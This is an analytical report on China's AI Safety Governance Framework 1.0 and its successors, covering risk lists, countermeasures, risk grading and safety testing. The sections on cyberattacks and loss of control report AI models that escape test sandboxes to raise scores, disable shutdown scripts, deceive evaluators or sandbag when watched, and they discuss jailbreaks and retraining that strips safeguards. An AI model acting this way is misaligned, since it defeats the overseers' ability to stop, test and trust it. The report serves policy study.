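# Technical countermeasures and governance measures in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0

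## What the framework is and how it pairs risks with measures

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes measures against them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the first version on 9 September 2024 and has since released two successors. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 21 technical countermeasures for those who build, run or use AI, and ten governance measures for government, industry and society. A table at the end links the three lists.

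### The committee and the regulator behind it

The Standardization Administration of China, which issues the country's national standards, formed TC260 (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024), but in practice the committee answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it "under the CAC". Wang Jingtao, who addressed the committee's plenary session as chairman in March 2026, was also a deputy director of the CAC, according to the agenda that SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published. The CAC treated the framework as its own success, and Gao Lin, one of its bureau directors, called it one of the government's "landmark achievements" (MLex, *Update to China's AI framework*, 2024).

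SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that by April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, and that its new working group on AI security had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens.

The committee wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to its opening paragraph. The initiative is President Xi Jinping's statement on how countries should develop and govern AI, which the CAC issued on 18 October 2023, according to the news site PYMNTS. This link and TC260's official English text suggest a foreign audience, but Sheehan and Singer rejected that reading when the second version came out. They noted that TC260 launched that version at China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a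 different AI initiative. They also pointed to the domestic standards that had followed version 1.0. The venue is weak evidence, because Cybersecurity Week is held every year and TC260 had used it in 2024 too, in Guangzhou. The standards are better evidence, because a text meant only for diplomats would hardly have needed them.

### Legal status

China's national standards are either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (GB/T), and companies may choose whether to follow the recommended ones. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes a tier below both, the "technical documents" that TC260 issues under its own name to prepare for a national standard or to substitute for one until it exists. The CAC called the framework a technical document when it announced version 2.0, according to the translation in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance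 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (Geopolitechs). The framework is therefore a technical document rather than a law or a national standard. It contains no penalties or deadlines. In it, TC260 proposes that the state register AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but does not specify the threshold.

A technical document can still lead to a more binding one. In March 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on the security of generative AI services, and by late May it had released a draft national standard for comment that kept most of the content. According to Geopolitechs, the committee dropped a requirement that companies build their services only on foundation models the authorities had on record, after Chinese industry objected. If the 2024 framework leads to regulation, some of its measures will probably be dropped in the same way.

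Lawyers differ in how much weight they give such a text. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law-firm note for clients, called version 1.0 "non-binding yet helpful guidance" and compared it with the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave version 3.0 more weight in an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen agreed that the text is guidance and not compulsory law, but called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, so the company had better meet it beforehand. The English version in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) translates the same word as "benchmark".

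Wen was describing what regulators may do, and no provision requires them to do it. The view is still plausible because the CAC guided the drafting and supervises many of the companies concerned. Sheehan and Singer add that China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. By January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out.

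### Two families of risk, seven groups

TC260 sorts the 26 risks by source into two groups of thirteen. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and application risks come from the way people use or misuse it.

Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms, such as hallucination, in which a generative model presents invented information as fact. Four concern data. An attacker can, for example, poison a training set by tampering with it or planting errors, which makes the finished model less accurate. The other three concern AI systems, by which TC260 means the software tools, computing infrastructure and supply chain on which a model depends. One of these is the openly political risk that "certain countries", presumably the United States above all, could use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and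 security, which helps explain why a chip shortage is on the list. Xinhua's English report on the launch used the phrase "security governance framework".

The application risks fall into four groups:

- **Cyberspace (five risks).** Synthetic faces and voices can be realistic enough to get past facial or voice recognition.
- **Real-world (three).** AI can greatly lower the skill that a non-expert needs to design or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
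- **Cognitive (two).** Personalised services can thicken "information cocoons", in which people meet only what already suits their preferences.
- **Ethical (three).** AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

Some risks appear in both families. Discrimination counts as an inherent risk when biased data or design choices produce it, and as an ethical risk when someone uses AI to label groups of people and treat them worse. Hallucination is listed as a model risk and again among the real-world risks, as a cause of accidents in fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis. Listing it twice is defensible, since the engineer who can reduce a model's errors is seldom the hospital manager who decides how far to rely on it. But TC260 attaches different measures to each entry, so the response depends on where a risk is classified.

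### The ten governance measures and who is to act

The technical countermeasures fill chapter 4 of the framework, with twelve for the inherent risks and nine for the application risks. Chapter 5 holds the governance measures:

- **5.1** Grade AI applications by type and risk level, and register the most capable systems and those in certain sectors.
- **5.2** Make AI services traceable, with digital certificates for public systems and labels on their output.
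- **5.3** Improve the rules on data security and personal information at each stage from training to output.
- **5.4** Build a system of responsible research and use, with ethics review, copyright arrangements and high-quality datasets.
- **5.5** Secure the supply chain through open-source sharing, more varied suppliers and joint development of chips and software.
- **5.6** Advance research on explainability, meaning how an AI system reaches its decisions and how people can correct its errors.
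- **5.7** Share information on vulnerabilities and threats, and prepare emergency plans and drills.
- **5.8** Train specialists in AI safety.
- **5.9** Educate officials, companies and the public, encourage industry self-regulation and set up a channel for complaints.
- **5.10** Cooperate internationally, and support an AI governance institution within the United Nations framework.

TC260 is much clearer about the duties of companies and users than about those of the state. A separate chapter of guidelines lists these duties by actor. Developers should, among other things, test their models regularly and make sure commercial versions can be reverted to an earlier one. Service providers should publish what their products can and cannot do, and report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, should keep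 AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Ordinary users have a shorter list, mostly about reading the terms and not sharing sensitive information.

The framework gives government departments their own guidelines only as users of AI. As regulators, they are the implied "we" in the "we should" that opens most sentences of chapter 5, and TC260 does not name the ministry that should handle registration or run the emergency drills. Industry associations have a more definite task, which is to write codes of conduct stricter than the regulations require.

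### How to read the closing table

The table has columns for risks, technical countermeasures and governance measures, but none for who should act. One row covers data leakage, which TC260 describes as the escape of data and personal information through improper processing, unauthorised access, malicious attacks or deceptive interactions. The middle column of that row lists two paragraphs, 4.1.2 (c) and 4.1.2 (d). Under paragraph (c), those who select training data should leave out sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which keeps the model from leaking it. Paragraph (d) calls for stronger security management wherever training data contains sensitive personal information or "important data", a category in Chinese law for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. The right-hand column lists measure 5.3, which calls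 for the state to improve regulations on data security and personal information.

Group by group, the pairing looks like this:

| Risk group | Risks | Technical countermeasures | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 6 | 4.1.1 (a)–(b) | 5.4, 5.6 |
| Data | 4 | 4.1.2 (a)–(f) | 5.3 |
| AI systems | 3 | 4.1.3 (a)–(d) | 5.5, 5.7 |
| Cyberspace | 5 | 4.2.1 (a)–(b) | 5.1, 5.2, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 |
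| Real-world | 3 | 4.2.2 (a)–(b) | 5.1, 5.2, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 4.2.3 (a)–(c) | 5.1, 5.2, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 |
| Ethical | 3 | 4.2.4 (a)–(b) | 5.1, 5.2, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 |

TC260 matches technical countermeasures to individual risks, but only within the same risk group, even where a countermeasure from another group clearly fits. For example, the rule on keeping weapons data out of training sets is missing from the table's row on weapons misuse. Governance measures are matched more broadly, to whole groups of inherent risks, and all thirteen application risks share the same five measures. An employee pasting an internal memo into a chatbot and an AI system escaping human control are therefore assigned the same governance measures, which range from grading to international cooperation.

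Each governance measure also appears exactly once in the table, which makes some of them look narrower than they are. For example, information sharing and emergency response (5.7) is listed only beside the three risks from AI systems, and not beside loss of control, where an emergency plan would seem most urgent. But in chapter 5, the measure covers safety incidents in AI technologies, products and services generally. The table is best used as an index to the chapters. Where the two disagree, the fuller wording of the chapters is the better guide to what TC260 intended.

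### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Its main addition was a set of principles for grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also records a third family of risks, "derivative" risks such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. (Geopolitechs attributes that family to version 1.0 as well, but the 2024 text has only two families.) TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, adds a risk management framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, and gives agents and robots their own groups of application risks. It also treats loss of control as a more immediate risk. Version 1.0 placed it last among the ethical risks,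 as something that might happen "in the future", whereas version 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators or take system permissions without authorisation among the ordinary model risks.

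## The technical countermeasures, risk by risk

Chapter 4 of Framework 1.0 is about four pages long, and most of its 21 countermeasures are one sentence long. None contains a figure or a test method, and TC260 mostly leaves developers, service providers and users to work out who does what.

| Paragraph | What developers, providers or users should do |
|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (a) | Keep improving explainability, with clear accounts of a system's structure, reasoning and outputs |
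| 4.1.1 (b) | Apply secure development standards that remove as many flaws and biases as possible |
| 4.1.2 (a) | Follow the rules on data collection and personal information from collection to deletion |
| 4.1.2 (b) | Protect intellectual property in training data and outputs |
| 4.1.2 (c) | Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training |
| 4.1.2 (d) | Follow data security and privacy rules where training data contains sensitive personal information or important data |
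| 4.1.2 (e) | Use truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, and filter out bad data promptly |
| 4.1.2 (f) | Follow the rules on cross-border data when serving users abroad, and export controls when supplying models abroad |
| 4.1.3 (a) | Disclose how systems work, what they can do and what risks they carry, and label outputs clearly |
| 4.1.3 (b) | Detect and reduce risks on platforms that host several models, so that an attack on the platform does not reach them |
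| 4.1.3 (c) | Run computing platforms safely and without interruption |
| 4.1.3 (d) | Consider the security of the supply chain, and track and repair flaws in software and hardware |
| 4.2.1 (a) | Protect models from interference and tampering while they run |
| 4.2.1 (b) | Install a data safeguard, so that outputs containing sensitive personal information or important data comply with the law |
| 4.2.2 (a) | Limit services to the user's actual situation and a preset scope, and cut features open to abuse |
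| 4.2.2 (b) | Get better at tracing end use, to prevent uses such as weapons manufacture |
| 4.2.3 (a) | Detect unexpected, untruthful and inaccurate outputs, and deal with them under the law |
| 4.2.3 (b) | Strictly prevent the abuse of systems that profile users from their queries |
| 4.2.3 (c) | Develop ways to test for AI-generated content, as a defence against "cognitive warfare" |
| 4.2.4 (a) | Filter training data and verify outputs to prevent discrimination |
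| 4.2.4 (b) | Equip AI in key sectors with efficient emergency controls |

### How specific they are, and where they miss

Four of these countermeasures, 4.1.2 (a), (d) and (f) and 4.2.1 (b), essentially just require compliance with other rules, so a company that already follows China's data laws has little more to do under them. The countermeasures that name something specific are more useful. For example, paragraph 4.2.4 (a) lists eight grounds of discrimination, including occupation and health, and a developer could write a set of test questions for each.

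Under 4.1.1 (a), one of the vaguer countermeasures, developers should explain a system's reasoning in a way that accurately reflects how it reached its output. Nobody can yet do this fully for a large neural network, and TC260 still lists opaque reasoning as a risk in version 3.0. Paragraph 4.1.1 (b) is vague in a different way. It calls for "secure development standards" without specifying methods, and TC260 lists it as a countermeasure to five of the six model risks, from bias to the theft of a model's parameters, which require quite different work. A developer reduces bias by changing the data and comparing outputs across groups of people, and prevents theft by controlling who can access the servers.

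The four countermeasures for AI systems are mostly ordinary cybersecurity, which companies know how to do. Even among these, 4.1.3 (d) does not match its risk, because tracking and repairing flaws will not replace a chip that export restrictions have cut off.

Other pairings in the closing table are stranger:

- When an employee pastes confidential material into a chatbot, the leak happens at the input. TC260 pairs this risk with 4.2.1 (b), a check on what the system puts out.
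- Fake content that misleads people gets only 4.2.1 (a), protection against tampering. The labelling of outputs, which would help, is in the row on software defects and backdoors.
- For accidents in self-driving or medical diagnosis the table gives 4.2.2 (b), the tracing of end use to stop weapons manufacture. The emergency controls of 4.2.4 (b) would fit far better.
- Against upheaval in employment, fertility and education, TC260 offers discrimination filters and emergency controls.

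Some of these may be slips in compiling the table. But a company that used it as a checklist would install the wrong safeguard.

Paragraph 4.1.2 (e) matches data poisoning more closely, although it is about data quality and attackers try to make poisoned data look like good data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, some research shows that poisoning takes relatively few resources whatever the size of the model. Two years after version 1.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. His comments appeared in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0.

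Weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control deserve a closer look because they could do the most damage. Leading AI companies single out much the same three risks. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of such companies, covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

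### Weapons misuse and open-weight models

Three countermeasures apply to weapons: excluding weapons data from training, limiting services and tracing end use. Together they are the chapter's most concrete response to any of the three risks.

These countermeasures work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. For example, a chemicals supplier might offer its customers a chatbot. The developer has kept weapons data out of training, so the model should know little about making a nerve agent. The supplier has restricted the service to questions about its catalogue, so a request for a synthesis route falls outside the preset scope. Since customers log in, the supplier can also see who keeps asking. TC260's guidelines for service providers add a contractual right to end the service early when a user misuses it.

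Most of these measures fail once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it as they like, including for attacks. The developer receives no logs and has no account to close. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, users can also retrain the model to get past its built-in safeguards, and nobody can contain it after release. End-use tracing and service limits therefore depend on developers keeping the weights private, which many leading Chinese developers do not do. TC260 itself encourages open release in governance measure 5.5, which calls for making AI technologies public under open-source terms.

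Only the exclusion of weapons data still works after a model is downloaded, because the developer applies it before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which a multi-stage filter had removed text on biological dangers. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated fields.

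This is good evidence for 4.1.2 (c), with two reservations. The models were small by current standards, and the experiment covered biology but not chemistry, missiles or nuclear physics. More seriously, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. TC260 raised the same concern in version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that extremists might obtain weapons knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents before answering. They also read version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. TC260 nevertheless kept the instruction to "ensure exclusion" of sensitive weapons data, and version 1.0 had not defined "sensitive". Strict filtering will also remove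 some legitimate biology and chemistry, and a developer who filters loosely can still claim to comply.

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but its only countermeasure was to better assess how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models to other models. Sheehan and Singer rightly call this "unsatisfying". Assessing inherited flaws may catch defects that developers passed on by accident, but it does not stop users from removing safeguards on purpose.

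In version 3.0, TC260 describes the problem more precisely. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and developers cannot repair every copy already in circulation. TC260 also criticises closed models for having opaque rules and being hard for outsiders to audit. The new version forbids certain acts when downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in the CCTV News programme on its release. That moves part of the duty from the developer, who has lost control of the model, to the downloader who now controls it. Chinese companies that care about their standing with regulators may comply, but criminals and users abroad have little reason to.

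It is unclear whether China will go further. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, because Chinese models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 were quickly closing the gap with the frontier. Later that month, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, and some observers thought this settled the question. Webster disagrees because Xi's next point was the need for security and controllability. He concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance open source with security and controllability. One possible compromise is staged release, in which a developer gives some users access before others, because it gives developers time to find problems while they can still hold a model back. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works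 on AI safety, reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

### Cyberattacks

The closing table of version 1.0 lists only one technical countermeasure for the use of AI in cyberattacks, 4.2.1 (a), which protects a running model from interference and tampering. But attackers can use a model against others without tampering with it, for example by asking a coding assistant for a password-stealing program.

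On a generous reading, the paragraph also covers "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, because these interfere with how it runs. TC260 also lists some of the same conduct, the design of cyber weapons that hit a wide range of targets, under real-world risks, where the limits on services and end-use tracing apply. A company that read the whole framework would therefore find a relevant measure outside the row on cyberattacks, but it would not work for downloaded models.

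Tests of Chinese coding models show how much safety depends on a model's own refusals. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published an assessment of 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

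The testers looked at three kinds of task. In the first, the model writes a program from a description in words. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. In the second, the tester gives the model existing code and asks for a malicious rewrite. The models resisted in 53.7% of cases. The third, in which the model explains code in words, produced errors but had less potential for misuse.

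CAICT tested these models with their original safeguards in place. A user who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it could probably get more harmful output from it, so the results more likely understate the risk from such models than overstate it. They do not show that Chinese models are worse than others, because CAICT tested no foreign or closed ones. They do show that a developer could have protected a model against tampering, as 4.2.1 (a) recommends, and still have released a tool that writes attack code for beginners.

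A model that can write working attack code may still fail to carry out an attack. In late 2025, a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions built a test of this called PACEbench, with several linked computers and real defences. According to Concordia AI, none of the seven frontier models they tested got past those defences, and the team concluded that current models did not pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. That conclusion was out of date by September 2026, when TC260, in version 3.0 of the framework, cited reports of models that had broken out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems to raise their scores.

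TC260 has accordingly reorganised the risk in version 3.0, which has a separate group of three entries for AI's impact on cybersecurity. The first is that attack skills spread to people who can instruct an AI in plain language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules and known samples fall behind. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack. Neither half of the 2024 countermeasure fits the third, because nobody has tampered with the model and no user has asked for an attack.

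### Loss of human control

TC260 pairs loss of control, the final entry in the 2024 list, with 4.2.4 (b) alone, the emergency controls for AI in key sectors.

A hospital or a power company should be able to cut off a system that fails, but this helps only after someone has noticed the failure. A model that evades control would probably do so first on its developer's own machines, during training or testing, and chapter 4 contains no request that developers look for such behaviour.

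In *AI Safety in China #17*, published in autumn 2024 within weeks of the framework's release, Concordia AI welcomed TC260's inclusion of weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, but judged that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". This is accurate for cyberattacks and loss of control but a little harsh for weapons, since two of the countermeasures explicitly name nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

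TC260 wrote in the 2024 framework that it would have to keep updating its control measures, and it has issued a new version every year. Some of what chapter 4 lacks also appears elsewhere in the document. Concordia AI itself credited the governance measures on explainability research, incident sharing and international standards. In the guidelines, TC260 wants developers to create reliable alignment algorithms, which keep a model's behaviour in line with human values, and to test models in sandboxes, closed environments where a failure does no harm. Users in key sectors also have a duty to keep AI under human control.

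This answers part of the criticism, but the guidelines do not specify which dangerous abilities developers should test for. When a test reveals a problem, the developer is expected to write a report and propose improvements. The guidelines do not call for delaying a release if the result is bad enough. Other developers had begun to link release decisions to test results. By late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models become more capable.

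Version 2.0 went further on control than on open weights. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. They also report that it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. A week after the release, TC260 issued practice guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. These add some detail to the emergency controls in the 2024 framework, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

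A stop button works only if the model cannot disable it. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Other models reportedly detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Such evasion undermines the 2024 developer guidelines, which depend on testing, as much as resisting shutdown undermines the one-click control of 2025. TC260 similarly says that these behaviours challenge both the ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests. It has also made preventing loss of control one of its five governance principles.

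Official bodies and scholars in China differ on how urgent loss of control is. In the report it published alongside the coding tests, CAICT gave the risk a "medium-low" priority, according to Concordia AI, because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted to go much further than emergency controls and give the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. In his July 2026 speech, Xi made his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, cautions that Chinese leaders may not share the international safety community's concern about alignment.

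### What monitoring has found since

Concordia AI has tested frontier models for these dangers since late 2025, and publishes risk indices for cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It tests American as well as Chinese models, so its overall figures do not reflect Chinese developers alone. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports early results in which the highest index reached so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then declined, which suggests that their developers had improved the safeguards.

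In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This roughly matches what one would expect from the 2024 countermeasures, which are specific about weapons but include little on loss of control, though the data also cover foreign developers who have no obligations to TC260. In August, Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July, and a change of method may account for some of the increase.

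## Grading AI applications and tracing AI services

Most of the countermeasures in chapter 4 apply to AI systems regardless of risk, but in measure 5.1 TC260 proposes to make duties depend on risk level. Authorities would classify AI systems by their features, functions and settings of use, and test them according to the risk they pose. Under "end-use management", they would set extra requirements for AI adoption by particular users and in particular settings. The state would also register systems that are used in certain sectors or whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, and would require safety protection for these systems from design to maintenance.

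In 2024, TC260 left the threshold open, defined no grades and did not list the sectors. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for testing by risk level and for tiered, category-based management, as quoted by 郭 and 冯 (2026) in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, an article on AI in schools. They see grading as a way to avoid both strict early rules that can stifle an industry and late or lax rules that make the harm harder to control.

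### Filing and the missing threshold

When version 1.0 came out, China already had something close to a register. MLex pointed out that developers of large models had to file with the authorities before offering their products.

This duty comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on generative AI services. It applies to services offered to the public with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means the ability to sway opinion or move people to act together. Providers of such generative services must also carry out a security assessment. By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), and the CAC added another 48 services in March 2026. Algorithm filings have passed 6,000, but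 that total spans several registration schemes, so it should not be added to the count of generative AI models.

The registration that TC260 proposed in 2024 would cover different systems from those that must file today. A modest chatbot open to the public may now have to file, while a far more capable model that a company uses only internally does not. A threshold based on computing and reasoning capacity would exempt the chatbot and cover the internal model. It would also cover unreleased models, which matters most for loss of control.

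The grading principles that followed still set no computing threshold. Their three factors are scenario, level of intelligence and scale, and none of these measures computing power. "Level of intelligence" is closest to the "reasoning capacity" in the 2024 framework, but someone has to judge it, usually after the model exists. A computing threshold is cruder and becomes outdated quickly as developers get more out of the same hardware, but a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will cross it.

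### From a concept to five levels

According to SESEC, version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 grades risks instead, so the same system can receive different grades depending on where it is used. For example, a model poses a small risk when it suggests recipes but a larger one when a pharmacy uses it to check prescriptions.

Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expected each sector's regulators to adapt it, and ten days after releasing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Grading was among the committee's priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules that adopt tiered, category-based supervision for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users (国家互联网信息办公室,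 2025, Article 3).

TC260 released its draft grading standard on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would assess their own products in two steps. They would first classify an application by its scenario, such as finance or education; its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and the system's capability and autonomy. They would then grade it by how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, using five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. If more than one level could apply, the strictest would be used.

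The length of the public comment period is unclear. China Briefing and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give a closing date of 13 September 2027, and China Briefing takes the 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. A mistake in the year seems more likely, because Chinese national standards are usually open for comment for 60 days, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026.

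### A hospital triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms, asks follow-up questions and suggests who should see a doctor first. The scenario is healthcare. The task is decision support if a member of staff confirms each suggestion, but it moves towards autonomous control if the software reorders the queue by itself. The assistant's capabilities include holding a conversation but not ordering tests or prescribing. TC260's draft security guide for healthcare, issued in June 2026, would keep physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), so the hospital would do well to have staff confirm each suggestion.

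The hospital then goes through the five risk domains in the draft's appendix. The failures and levels below are invented for illustration.

| Risk domain | What could go wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes the assistant offline on a busy evening | General |
| Information | Patients' descriptions of their symptoms leak | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | The assistant ranks a heart attack as non-urgent | Major |
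| Cognition and derivative risks | Staff stop questioning the suggestions | General |
| Ethics | The assistant underrates pain in older patients | Relatively serious |

A missed heart attack may be rare, but it can kill. The whole assistant therefore counts as a major risk, because the strictest level among the entries determines its grade. Averaging the levels would have obscured this risk, since the other entries are milder.

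The rule could lead a cautious hospital to grade nearly every medical application as major, because almost any of them can contribute to a death in some chain of events. Grading would then no longer separate the dangerous products from the rest. A less cautious hospital could lower the level by calling the heart attack very improbable. Both outcomes are possible because probability is hard to estimate for a new product and the company making the estimate has an interest in the result.

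Much therefore depends on how regulators adapt the scheme to their sectors. In July 2026 TC260 also invited participants to draft security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, which could give hospitals firmer guidance on what counts as major. 郭 and 冯 write that schools already use AI in teaching, assessment and administration, but that standards are missing and supervision has gaps. They want separate risk thresholds and entry requirements for different uses.

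A more basic weakness is that this scheme grades applications. That works better for a hospital assistant, whose dangers come mostly from where it is used, than for an open-weight model, which has no fixed setting. AI Safety in China reports a proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, for tiers based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. A highly capable model that would pose serious threats if misused would fall into the top tier before anyone had built an application on it. They do not think open-source models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly, and they want a permanent centre to assess the risks. Such a tier would address the weapons and cyberattack risks in the 2024 list far better than grading by application.

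### Tests to match the grades

Grades are of little use without tests that distinguish the levels. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that under version 3.0's assessment system, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check them. This would make companies less tempted to grade their own products leniently, provided that the outside testers have good tests.

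State-backed institutes are building them. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original version of 2024 covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT has added three areas:

- frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
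- the safety of agents and the platforms on which they run.

The second of these is what a grading scheme based on scenarios needs, and the first goes beyond it.

CAICT has so far published results for only part of this range. By 2025 its published tests had narrowed to hallucination and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 cover agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This should concern regulators, because an agent could pass tests of its written output and still act unsafely. The categories announced for the first half of 2026 left out much of the new benchmark. CAICT also anonymises its results, so a hospital cannot use them to choose between two products.

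A second institute, also under the industry ministry, started on another benchmark in July 2026, arguing that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. It has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The method combines human oversight with stress tests and "fuzzing", in which software feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Two benchmarks may catch more faults than one, but unless the regulators agree on which results correspond to which of the five levels, a company could choose the test on which its product scores better.

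### What an agent may decide

The clearest step from grading towards imposing duties concerns AI agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to determine where agents may be used and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the ministries rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. This is close to what TC260 called end-use management in 2024, since the regulator decides on the setting as well as the product.

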